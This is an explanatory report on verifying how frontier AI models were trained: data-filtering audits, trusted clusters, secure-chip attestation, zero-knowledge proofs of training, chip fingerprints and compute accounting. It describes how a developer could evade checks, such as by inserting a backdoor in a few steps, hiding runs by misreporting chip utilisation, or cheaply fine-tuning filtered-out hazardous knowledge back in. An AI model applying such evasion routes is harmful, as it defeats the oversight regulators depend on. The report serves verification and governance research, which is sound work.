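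Cloud and colleagues, however, proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's output almost always moves the student towards the teacher's trait. The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, so both results can be true. The risk in pretraining, which updates all the weights, may therefore be small. The risk is harder to judge for OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found the most consistent effects, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The traits were also simple, as Nature Asia notes in its summary, and more complex traits may behave differently.

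As a precaution, the Prover should record which model wrote each generated document and commit to that record along with the text. Cloud and colleagues likewise conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine where data and models come from. With this record, the Verifier could look for data written by a model related to the one being trained. Such data is common in reinforcement learning. But the Verifier would still be relying on the Prover's claim about which model wrote each document, unless it also had a reliable record of how the Prover generated the data.

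### Does clean data mean a harmless model?

A rule might require developers to filter certain subjects out of the training data so that the model never learns them. Random samples are a good way to check whether a Prover applied such a filter. The keyword filter of O'Brien and colleagues flagged 8.42% of the documents in their original corpus. If a Prover falsely claimed to have applied it to a similar corpus, the chance that none of 100 random documents would be flagged is only about 1 in 6,600.

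There is good evidence that filtering training data reduces what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered data. These models did no better than chance on one test of knowledge related to biological threats, and their general abilities didn't suffer. They also resisted further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter removed.

Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. After they removed whole medical documents, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. When they instead removed individual medical tokens wherever they occurred, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than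 1/7,000 of the compute.

Still, a clean sample is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because even a small share of a huge corpus is a lot of text. The 15 billion tokens that could remain after 3,000 clean samples are 50 times what O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore the missing knowledge. The comparison is rough, since text scattered through pretraining may have a different effect from text concentrated at the end. After 3 million clean samples, only 15 million tokens could remain, a twentieth of what they used.

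Users can also supply what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions about biological threats well if the prompt included a passage with the answer. A model that can search the web might add such a passage to its prompt.

Someone with access to the weights can also train the model on the missing data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on tasks involving viral proteins, and the gap widened with model size. But fine-tuning on the removed data restored the lost performance, and the computing cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights.

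Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering by O'Brien and colleagues would also cost less than $100 in computing, assuming the right data is available. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the main obstacle, because the biology texts they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. They suggest that a model can learn precise facts only from the few documents that contain them, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without depending on any particular document.

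So a Verifier that wants to know whether a model is dangerous should test the final weights as well as the data. If others will be able to download or fine-tune the model, the Verifier should also test it after further training on the subject missing from the data.

### Privacy, copyright and targeted searches

Opening a sample exposes the documents in it. They may contain personal information, text that the Prover has licensed but may not pass on, or data that the Prover paid experts to write. A sample of 3 million documents would hand over about 3 billion tokens. On a trusted cluster, the Verifier's staff could read the documents and take away only the counts. (Cryptographic proofs can hide even more.)

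Letting the Prover exempt sensitive documents would be risky, because it could hide prohibited ones among them. If a rule allows refusals, the Verifier should count every refused document as prohibited. Five refusals in an otherwise clean sample of 3,000 would raise the 95% bound from 0.1% to 0.35%.

When the Verifier knows what it is looking for, such as the questions of a particular test, a copyrighted book, or a list of hazardous papers, searching the whole dataset is far more effective than sampling it. An exact search would find a single matching document among 15 billion, while a random sample of 3 million would have a 0.02% chance of including it. The Verifier should keep its search terms secret until the Prover has committed to the data, so that the Prover can't reword the matching passages. Random samples are still necessary because they can turn up kinds of content that nobody thought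 to search for.

The Verifier can also combine the two approaches by sampling more heavily where it expects problems. Suppose 1% of the corpus, or 150 million documents, are biology papers. If 3,000 randomly chosen biology papers are all clean, at most about 150,000 of the biology papers are prohibited. If the same number of clean samples came from the whole corpus, up to about 15 million documents could still be prohibited. But the Prover could have labeled prohibited papers as something else, so the Verifier also has to sample the rest of the corpus.

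## What can be proved without revealing the model or the data?

Most of the checks described so far require the Verifier to use the Prover's checkpoints, training code and data. Anyone who copied those files would have a model that may have cost $100 million to train, and much of what they would need to train the next one. Few companies would put these files on a regulator's ordinary computers, and no state would give them to a rival.

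### Checking secret files on a trusted cluster

Shavit proposes running the checks on a trusted cluster, an isolated set of computers that tests the files without showing them to the Verifier.

1. The Prover sends the Verifier hashes of its code and settings, of each checkpoint, and of the training data in order. It may also have to reveal a few less sensitive numbers, such as the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, so that the Verifier can see which segments look odd.
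2. The Verifier chooses which segments to replay and which documents to examine. It gives the cluster their hashes and the program that will do the checking.
3. The Prover loads the files. The cluster hashes them and confirms that they match.
4. The cluster replays the segments and runs any other agreed tests, such as a benchmark on the final weights.
5. The cluster outputs "passed" or "failed". It has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage, so the files don't leave it. A failure leads to an investigation.

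Yes-or-no answers reveal very little information. A thousand of them contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, while the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes. But a single answer can be sensitive if the question is specific enough, such as whether the dataset contains a particular customer's documents.

The Prover will therefore want to know what the tests do, and the Verifier will want to keep some of them secret so that the Prover can't prepare for them. Baker and colleagues discuss the same conflict for tests run on secure chips. They suggest that both sides approve a program that limits what any test can do. The program might let a test run the model but not read individual weights, and allow it to output only a tiny result.

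The two sides also have to agree on when the cluster should report a failure. Hardware noise can make a replay fail even when the Prover is honest. If the cluster reports the failure without first repeating the replay, the Prover could face an investigation that exposes the files the cluster was supposed to protect.

### Who builds the cluster, and with which chips?

Shavit suggests that a trusted third party could run the cluster or, if there is none, that the Prover and Verifier could oversee it jointly. The Verifier has to be sure that the cluster computes correctly, and the Prover has to be sure that it leaks nothing.

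This is probably manageable for a company and its own government. It is much harder between rival states, because one side may suspect that the other's chipmakers have built in a back door. Baker and colleagues list building small clusters that both sides can physically secure as one of the remaining tasks.

The cluster should also resemble the Prover's hardware, because different chips round numbers differently. Shavit suggests building one cluster for each type of training chip, but says keeping them compatible with the Provers' systems could be quite difficult.

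The trusted cluster can be much smaller than the Prover's. Meta spread each copy of Llama 3.1 405B over 128 chips. If the trusted cluster had only 128 H100s and ran at 40% utilisation, one training step would take about 13 minutes, compared with 6 seconds on Meta's 16,384 chips. Replaying 300 segments out of 100,000 would take 26 days. But the smaller cluster would add numbers in a different order, so the Verifier would need either to allow for small differences in the results or to use bit-exact software such as CertiSum.

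Shavit also mentions a way to avoid most of this computing. The Verifier could ask the Prover to recompute extra checkpoints between two reported ones in its own data centre, so that a neutral cluster would only have to check the answers. This would work if the Verifier could ask questions that have valid answers only when the transcript is authentic, but finding such questions is still a research problem.

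### Attestation by secure chips

Secure hardware can provide evidence of what the Prover's own chips did. Chipmakers call this approach Confidential Computing. The parties encrypt their files so that only one approved program on one particular chip can read them. The chip runs the program and signs the result with a key that the chip's owner can't extract. This signed statement, called an attestation, could confirm, for example, that certain code and data produced a certain set of weights.

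Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used such chips in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Researchers with small budgets have broken several leading companies' versions of these features, although some products have become harder to break.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, open-source processor that monitors everything going in and out. These processors could combine their records into one signed claim, such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP", without revealing the exact figure. Opening the case would erase the signing keys.

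There are several technical obstacles, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators. They also object that only a few companies could make such chips, so an international agreement would depend on those companies' honesty.

### The first proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require a shared cluster or trust in a chipmaker. Shavit preferred the cluster because in 2023 these proofs weren't practical for long sequences of training steps on models with billions of weights. They have improved since, but proving a whole large run still isn't feasible.

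According to *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023), such a proof should show that the Prover has a dataset matching one commitment and a model matching another, and that a stated training algorithm produced the model from the dataset. The Verifier knows the algorithm, including the architecture, the learning rate and the number of steps, but learns neither the data nor the weights.

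They built a proof of this kind for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs to predict a yes or a no. Their method asks the Prover to simulate a group of imaginary parties who train the model together:

1. The Prover splits every number into random-looking shares and gives one to each party. A few shares alone reveal nothing about the number.
2. It carries out the training on the shares and commits to everything each party saw.
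3. The Verifier picks some of the parties at random.
4. The Prover shows that these parties' records are consistent with honest training. A false calculation would probably leave an inconsistency.

On its own, this method produces a proof as large as the whole computation. Garg and colleagues therefore used compact proofs for the additions and multiplications, and revealed parts of the records only for operations such as rounding.

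The dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 numbers each. Training took about 1 second, and the proof took 4,208 seconds, or 70 minutes. The Prover spent most of this time checking the data, which it wouldn't have to repeat for another model trained on the same dataset. The Verifier needed less than half a minute. These times exclude a preparatory phase that doesn't depend on the data or the model.

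Later systems handled neural networks. *zkDL* (2023) combined the proofs for different layers and steps instead of proving each in turn. It proved a training step in under a second for a network with 10 million weights, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). Kaizen (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) took about 15 minutes per step for the image classifier VGG-11. The two times aren't directly comparable, partly because VGG-11 uses the same weights at many positions in an image and so does far more arithmetic per weight.

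In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied proofs to large language models. Their system, now called VeriLoRA, proves one step of LoRA fine-tuning, including the forward pass, the backward pass and the update of the small set of added weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the proof takes 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the training step.

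At the same ratio, proving a $100 million pretraining run would cost $100 billion. The real ratio could well be higher, because pretraining changes all of the weights.

### Why these proofs are so slow

AI chips are fast because they use rounded numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The proofs instead use exact whole-number arithmetic, often with numbers about 256 bits long, and a GPU needs many operations to multiply two numbers that long.

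The proof also has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. In an example from Xia and colleagues, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total for a single fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights. The step fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because VeriLoRA works on one layer at a time.

Exact arithmetic causes another problem. As with zkLLMPoT, the proof applies to a whole-number copy of the model, so the calculation it proves differs slightly from the one the Prover's chips carried out during training. That may not matter to a customer who wants evidence of honest fine-tuning, but a Verifier who wants to compare the proof with fingerprints from the original run needs the original calculation.

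Proving is getting faster. Xia and colleagues list a newer fine-tuning system that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs and can combine the proofs of all steps into one. For running models, they cite a company's report that its system proves 53 tokens per second on one H100 for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights. Training is harder to prove because it also requires proving the backward pass and the weight updates.

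### A design for large pretraining runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reduce the computation needed by proving only random samples of the run. They also keep the architecture secret, unlike the earlier proofs of training. Their design has a preparation stage, records that build up during training, and proofs that the Verifier can demand.

Before training, the Prover writes a private specification that precisely describes one training step. It lists every operation and its dimensions, the optimizer, the number format, how the program draws batches, and the order in which the chips add their results. The combined fingerprint that the Prover publishes before training contains only a hash of this specification. A public checking program later reads the specification as a secret input, so the same program works for any model that uses the supported operations.

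At every training step, the Prover's GPUs compute a Merkle root as a commitment to each of six tables of numbers in each layer: the layer's input and output, the queries, keys and values, and the result of attention. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so each step produces 756 roots. The Prover links the roots from each step into a public hash chain.

**Network taps.** All of these commitments come from the Prover, who could invent a consistent set for a calculation that never took place. The Verifier therefore installs taps on the cables between servers to hash the traffic without changing it. Programmable network cards in the Prover's servers could instead hash the traffic and sign the results, but this is less secure. Neither method covers traffic between GPUs in the same server.

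The first-step proof begins after the Prover has published its commitments. The Verifier picks random documents from the committed dataset. The Prover trains for one step on them, then proves that they belong to the dataset and that the step followed the secret specification. This shows that the specification was used in a real calculation, but it doesn't cover later steps.

The proof also doesn't show that the starting weights were random. A Prover could commit to already-trained weights, and the first training step would still be correct. Shavit's rule about using a public random-number generator would prevent this, but the Prover would have to prove in zero knowledge that it had followed the rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave such a check to a later version.

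### How a sampled step proof works

The Verifier commits to a random seed before training and reveals it only after the Prover's hash chain is final. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the Prover has to prove. This prevents the Prover from predicting the selection and the Verifier from changing it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate the proof with a small network on two servers. The first server multiplies a batch by a weight matrix, replaces any negative results with zero, and sends the output to the second server. If the Verifier selects one number in that output, the Prover reloads the weights, repeats the calculation and proves that:

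1. the input numbers belong to the committed input
2. the weights belong to the committed weights
3. multiplying and adding them in the declared order, with the declared rounding, gives the committed result
4. replacing negative values with zero gives the committed output
5. the same number appears in the right place in the message that the tap hashed

The Verifier sees only the hashes and a proof that all five statements are true.

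Other checks link the samples to the rest of the run. One layer's output must be the next layer's input, and each step's new weights must follow from the old weights, the gradient and the declared optimizer.

Unlike VeriLoRA, this design proves the rounded arithmetic that the GPUs performed. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, then checks the rounding with whole-number equations. Checking one multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations. That is a lot of computation, but the Prover only has to do it for the sampled numbers.

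The Prover must be able to recover the weights from any step the Verifier selects. Storing the weights from the last 100 steps of Llama 3.1 405B would take 81 terabytes, which is feasible, but a million steps would take 810 petabytes. To recover the weights from older steps, the Prover would have to replay the training bit for bit from a saved checkpoint. It could also divide the run into short periods and answer all questions about one period before deleting that period's files, but that version needs its own security analysis.

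The Verifier still learns the model's number of layers from the length of the chain of commitments. If the Prover publishes both its total compute and its number of tokens, the Verifier can also estimate the number of weights using the 6ND rule. For Llama, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 15.6 trillion tokens imply about 406 billion weights.

### What 4,605 samples can detect

For most matrix multiplications in a selected step, the Verifier samples 4,605 numbers from the result. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, if at least 1% of the numbers are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 10⁻²⁰. The calculation is

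0.99^4,605 ≈ 7.9 × 10⁻²¹

so the claim is correct, and 4,583 samples would have been enough. The slightly higher figure comes from a common approximation, which divides the natural logarithm of 10²⁰ by 1%.

The sample is much less effective against smaller deviations:

| Share of numbers that are wrong | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 63% |
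| One number in 33.6 million | 99.99% |

The last row covers the output of Llama's query matrix on 2,048 tokens. A wrong number in that output may also change later results, which gives the Verifier more chances to find it.

The design uses only 500 samples of the attention output because each one takes much more work to prove. The chance of missing a 1% deviation there is 0.7% rather than 10⁻²⁰. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rely mainly on the commitments before and after attention to catch errors there.

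These figures all assume that the Verifier has selected a false step. If 1% of the steps are false and the Verifier samples 1,000, the probability that it misses all of the false ones is 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. If only one step in a million is false, a sample of that size has a 0.1% chance of including it. The design therefore catches widespread cheating well but, like replaying random segments, is weak against a backdoor that the Prover inserted in a few steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call the method "detection-grade".

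### The estimated overhead

The Prover can answer questions of different sizes. These are the estimates for Llama 3.1 405B:

| What the Prover has to prove | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six neighbouring layers, forwards or backwards | 11 minutes | $360 |
| A whole step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

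The paper's example of a realistic audit combines 10,000 proofs of the first kind, 500 of the second, 100 of the third and 10 of the last. It would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

Changes to the training itself would add more overhead. Bit-exact training would add 1.6% to 8.2%, and hashing the intermediate results would add 0.5% to 1.5%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a total overhead of about 2% to 10%. They think a deployable proof of concept could be ready within about 36 months of June 2026, or by mid-2029.

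By contrast, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at about 500,000 times. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

The new estimate is much lower mainly because the Prover proves far less, so the two overheads are for different guarantees. Llama's query matrix alone produces 33.6 million numbers for 2,048 tokens, so checking 4,605 of them reduces the work by a factor of about 7,300. The Prover then does this for only a tiny fraction of the steps. Even with the first saving, proving every step of a million-step run would take 140 times as much computation as the training.

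The estimates are also for a system nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of bit-exact training for a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs, then applied it to a model 58 times larger on thousands of GPUs. They say the proving speed they assumed may be optimistic. The $14,000 estimate for a whole step is based on 2,048 tokens, but Llama's batches contained 16 million. The Verifier would have to sample from the nearly 8,000 pieces of that size in each step, or the Prover would have to pay for a larger proof.

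### Problems that could raise the cost

The paper lists thirteen open problems. One is the backward pass of attention, which takes 23% to 82% longer when it has to be bit-exact. The whole run slows down less because this pass is only part of the work. If it took up a tenth of the time for each step, an 82% slowdown in the pass would lengthen the step by 8.2%.

That share grows with the length of the texts. In the paper's measurements, the overhead for the whole step rose from 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% with texts of 8,192. Developers also train on much longer texts, and the overhead for those parts of a run could exceed the estimated 2% to 10%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want a new method that slows attention's backward pass by less than 5%.

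The estimate also leaves out the effect of splitting each matrix across the eight GPUs in a server, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B. The GPUs then have to add up their partial results in every layer. With the usual fast settings, large sums of this kind didn't come out the same each time. The settings that fixed this cut communication speed by 64% to 89%. Even the faster of them could add 6% to 10% to the time each step takes, though the effect may be small if the GPUs can keep calculating while they communicate. A custom program for adding the results might remove most of the slowdown.

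To use the taps, the Verifier has to know which bytes on a cable correspond to which numbers in the model. This is another unsolved problem, because NVIDIA's communication software doesn't use a fixed, public format.

Random hardware errors also complicate the design. Large data centres see roughly one undetected calculation error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of 10 million GPU-hours would contain 100 to 1,000. These errors could make an honest Prover fail a check, or let a dishonest one pass off a deliberate change as an accident. Nobody yet has a reliable statistical test to distinguish hardware errors from deliberate changes.

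### Has anyone proved backpropagation in zero knowledge?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the riskiest part of their plan to be a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of gradients in the backward pass. They say they would have to redesign the protocol if such a proof turned out to be impossible.

zkDL proved training steps for a network with 10 million weights, and VeriLoRA proves the backward pass through language models with up to 13 billion. One paper's statement that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with a million or more weights is therefore wrong as worded.

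Their more detailed statement is narrower and fits the evidence. They write that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. VeriLoRA works with a version of the model converted to whole numbers and calculates weight gradients only for the small add-on, whereas pretraining needs them for every weight.

VeriLoRA's success makes a fundamental obstacle less likely, because the backward pass uses mostly the same kinds of operations in both cases. The remaining difficulty is reproducing the GPU's rounding exactly without too much computation. As a modest first test, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving gradients that match the GPU's bit for bit, for a transformer with at least a million weights.

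### Comparing the methods for each property

Zero-knowledge proofs work only for questions that both sides have turned into equations, while a trusted cluster can run almost any program. If a Verifier finds something suspicious, it can write a new test and run it on the cluster the same day, provided the test stays within the agreed limits. This is especially useful when searching for dangerous abilities or backdoors, because the Verifier may not know in advance what to look for.

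A trusted cluster also needs no new cryptography, so it seems the better option for large pretraining runs today. Zero-knowledge proofs are more attractive when the two sides can't agree on a cluster, or when the question is narrow, such as a model's loss on a certain text. The table's overheads for the cryptographic methods are estimates, and only zkLLMPoT has working parts that researchers have timed.

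| Property | Method | What the Verifier learns | What a pass proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | Replay on a trusted cluster | Pass or fail | The declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next in the replayed segments | 0.3% of training compute for 300 of 100,000 segments |
| Architecture and weights | Sampled step proofs | Hashes, number of layers, rough size | The sampled calculations follow a secret specification fixed before training | 2–10% of training cost, plus 0.33% for the proofs |
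| Loss | Trusted cluster | The loss, or whether it is in an agreed range | The checkpoint has this loss on the chosen text | Running the model once on the text |
| Loss | zkLLMPoT | The architecture and the loss | A whole-number copy of the committed model has this loss on the chosen text | 41–59 seconds per 512 tokens for models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights |
| Compute | Trusted cluster | The total, or whether it is under a limit | The declared code and number of steps give this total | Almost nothing beyond the replays |
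| Compute | Running counter | The running total | The total stays under the ceiling, if the sampled steps are representative | $15,000–25,000 for a $100 million run, plus the 2–10% |
| Training data | Classifier on a trusted cluster | Number of flagged documents | The classifier flags this share of the sample or of the whole dataset | Running the classifier, plus any human review |
| Training data | Data-content attestation | An upper limit on the flagged share | The public classifier flags no more than this share, with a small chance of error | About $7 million for 500 full step proofs, plus the 2–10% |

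## What does a proof of one run leave out?

Suppose a Prover gives flawless proof that it trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on harmless data. The proof would not show whether the Prover also secretly trained another model on other chips in the same months.

A Verifier that wants to enforce a limit on training therefore also has to look for undeclared runs. This is harder than checking a declared run, because the Verifier has no transcript to start from and is trying to establish that no undeclared run took place.

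### Fingerprints saved by the chips

Shavit's solution starts from the hardware. Large runs need many specialised chips, and during training those chips have to hold the model's weights in memory. The chips could keep a record of this, as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the Prover's own storage. If the moments were predictable, a Prover could load harmless weights just before each one.
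2. The firmware hashes the copy. It stores the hash on the chip, or signs it and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts.
3. An inspector later reads the hashes from a random selection of chips.
4. For each hash, the Prover must provide a transcript of a run that explains it. If it can't, or if the transcript is of a forbidden run, the Verifier has caught a violation.

Shavit accepts that a Prover that owns a chip can probably find a way to disable its firmware, but expects most such attacks to damage the chip in ways that an inspector would notice. Inspectors therefore look for tampering as well as reading the log. They also check the serial number, to make sure the Prover hasn't sold the chip and presented another. If a Prover doesn't want foreign inspectors in its data centre, it can send the selected chips to a neutral site.

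### How many chips do inspectors have to check?

Inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip. Shavit calculates the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period as

s = [ ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q) ] × Tₘ ÷ T

where

q = [ H ÷ (a × T × C) ] × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, H is the run's size in FLOP, and T is its length in days. C is the number of chips the Prover owns, a is the FLOP each can do per day, f is the average number of fingerprints a chip saves per day, and Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period.

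The quantity q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip is incriminating. In one row of Shavit's table from 2023, H is 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the Prover owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100s. Each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching the run. With a run that lasts a year and monitoring periods of 30 days, the calculation goes like this:

- The run needs 314 chips, or 0.314% of the total.
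- Each of those chips has a 95% chance of saving at least one fingerprint in 30 days, so q is about 0.298%.
- ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00298) is about 771.

Inspectors therefore have to check 771 chips a year, or about 63 a month, which is less than 1% of the Prover's chips. A Prover gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more chances to find one of them.

Because of how H is defined, the 90% chance of detection applies only to a run that reaches twice the limit. A fingerprint from the first 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't show a violation, because the Prover could have stopped there and stayed within the limit. To catch runs nearer the limit, inspectors would have to halve H in the formula, which raises the number of inspections to about 1,540.

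### What today's chip numbers change

A stock of 100,000 chips no longer looks large. Baker and colleagues put the development of leading models at close to hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, and Erben and colleagues mention that Meta alone announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s. The number of inspections grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of chips:

| Chips owned | Inspections per year for a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
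|---|---|
| 100,000 | 771 |
| 350,000 | about 2,700 |
| 1 million | about 7,700 |
| 10 million | about 77,200 |

Faster chips have the same effect, because a hidden run needs fewer of them. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, the total grows about 12-fold in three years, and so does the number of inspections needed to catch a run of a fixed size.

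Even so, the inspections seem manageable for an international body. Shavit estimated that a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The number of inspections also falls as the limit rises. A run ten times as large needs only about a tenth as many, so a limit that kept pace with the largest runs would still need few inspections. A fixed limit would need steadily more, and a limit that regulators lowered to keep up with better training methods would need more still.

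The bigger weaknesses come from chips that never enter the draw. Companies had bought hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them all. Researchers also use the same chips for work such as climate modelling. Shavit knows of no simple way to distinguish such work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. The Verifier also needs a reliable list of who owns which chips, which means tracking each chip from the few factories that make them. Erben and colleagues note that the technology for the whole system isn't available yet.

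### Four claims to verify

Baker and colleagues divide the task of verifying rules on large-scale AI into four subgoals:

| Subgoal | What the Verifier has to establish | Example of a method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The Prover did the declared work as declared | Segment replay |
| 1.B | The declared work follows the rules | Tests on the model, data and code |
| 2.A | Known data centres did no other large-scale work | Compute accounting |
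| 2.B | The Prover has no large hidden data centres or collections of chips | Tracking chips from the factory |

A proof of a training run helps only with 1.A and 1.B. If all four claims are true, the Prover can't have broken the rules on a large scale.

A Prover that wants to cheat will choose the subgoal where it is least likely to be caught. If the chance of detection is 99% for three subgoals and 20% for hidden data centres, the chance of catching a careful cheat is about 20%. Making the proof of training ten times as reliable would barely change that, which is a good reason not to judge a verification scheme by its cryptography alone.

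Many technical proposals leave 2.B to other work. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going in and out of a cluster. This method provides evidence for 1.A and 2.A but isn't designed to find undeclared chips.

People may be the best source of evidence on hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, which can help with all four subgoals and don't require new technology. It is hard to know how well these would work, since a secret project with a small, loyal staff might produce no whistleblower.

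### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means showing that the declared workloads add up to all the work a set of chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes three stages. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the Verifier checks the entries, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

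The Verifier can leave only a small share of chip time unaccounted for. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. Suppose the Verifier can confirm what the chips did in 95% of them. At 40% utilisation, the remaining 10.8 million chip-hours are enough for 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP at that utilisation, the Verifier would have to account for about 97% of the chip-hours.

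Even with a complete register, the Prover can hide a run by exaggerating how long the declared work took. At 40% utilisation, a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 27 million H100-hours. If the Prover claims only 30% utilisation, the same run appears to take 36 million. The Prover could use the extra 9 million hours for a secret run of about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and replaying the declared run would reveal nothing wrong.

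The Verifier therefore needs to know how efficiently the Prover's chips could have done the work. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the declared workload with physical measurements, such as the power the chips drew. This comparison requires models of workloads and power use, which they list among the problems that still need research.

Even if a developer proved the final training run of every model it released, most of its research compute would still be unaccounted for. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Denain and Wu explain that developers use most of their research compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release.

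One alternative is to make large training runs impractical on some of the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry the text that users send and receive but not the gradients that chips exchange in a large run. The Verifier would then only have to check the cables and watch for changes.

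### What can happen after the recorded run

A finished model can be changed with too little computing for any of these methods to detect. For example, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens would take a Prover about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 13 hours on 128 H100s at 40% utilisation. If each chip saved a fingerprint every ten days, only about seven of the 128 would save one in that time. If the Prover owned 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to check about 28,000 of them for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the seven.

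Merging is even quicker, because averaging two models of this size takes about 10¹² operations, which a single chip can do in seconds. Shavit also warns that once a forbidden model exists, people can copy its weights without leaving a trace.

A Verifier therefore can't rely on compute monitoring to find small changes. It has to examine the model in use, either by matching the model's weights to the record or by testing the model again.

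Adding tools to a model doesn't change its weights. A developer might give a model a web browser, or write software that lets many copies work together. The hash of the deployed weights would still match the transcript, but the system could do things the model couldn't when the Verifier tested it.

Longer reasoning has a similar effect. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that the consequences for regulation depend on whether developers use this extra compute to improve answers for customers or to help train the next model. Only the second use would appear in a training transcript. Erben and colleagues would exclude compute spent on customers' answers from compute thresholds, because the companies that build on a model often decide how much of it to use. That makes sense for deciding which developers have duties, but the training total then can't serve as a limit on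 what the finished system can do.

### Training that current proofs handle poorly

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues left three kinds of training out of their design, but they describe what it would take to cover each one.

In reinforcement learning, the Prover can't commit to the training data in advance, but it could commit to the random seeds. A model's weights, the prompt and the seed determine its answers, so a proof could show that the stored answers are the ones the model would have written at that point in training.

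The proof also has to cover the rewards. If a fixed program assigns them, for instance by running tests on code the model writes, the Prover can include that program in its specification. If another model scores the answers, that model needs its own training record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks that a program can grade.

Training with outside tools would be harder to verify. If the model searches the web during training, its answers also depend on pages that may have changed by the time of the audit. The Prover would have to save what the model saw, and the Verifier would need some other way to check that those pages were real.

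In a **mixture-of-experts model**, the router chooses experts during training, so the Prover can't list the choices beforehand. The Prover would have to commit to them at every step and prove that the router made them, with a fixed rule for ties. The choices also determine which chips exchange data, which makes it harder to match the traffic on a cable to the numbers in the model.

Replay on a trusted cluster avoids much of this, because the Verifier runs the router again. But if two experts have almost the same score, a rounding difference could send a token to the wrong one. Hardware noise would therefore probably cause larger errors than in a model without experts, which makes bit-exact training especially useful here.

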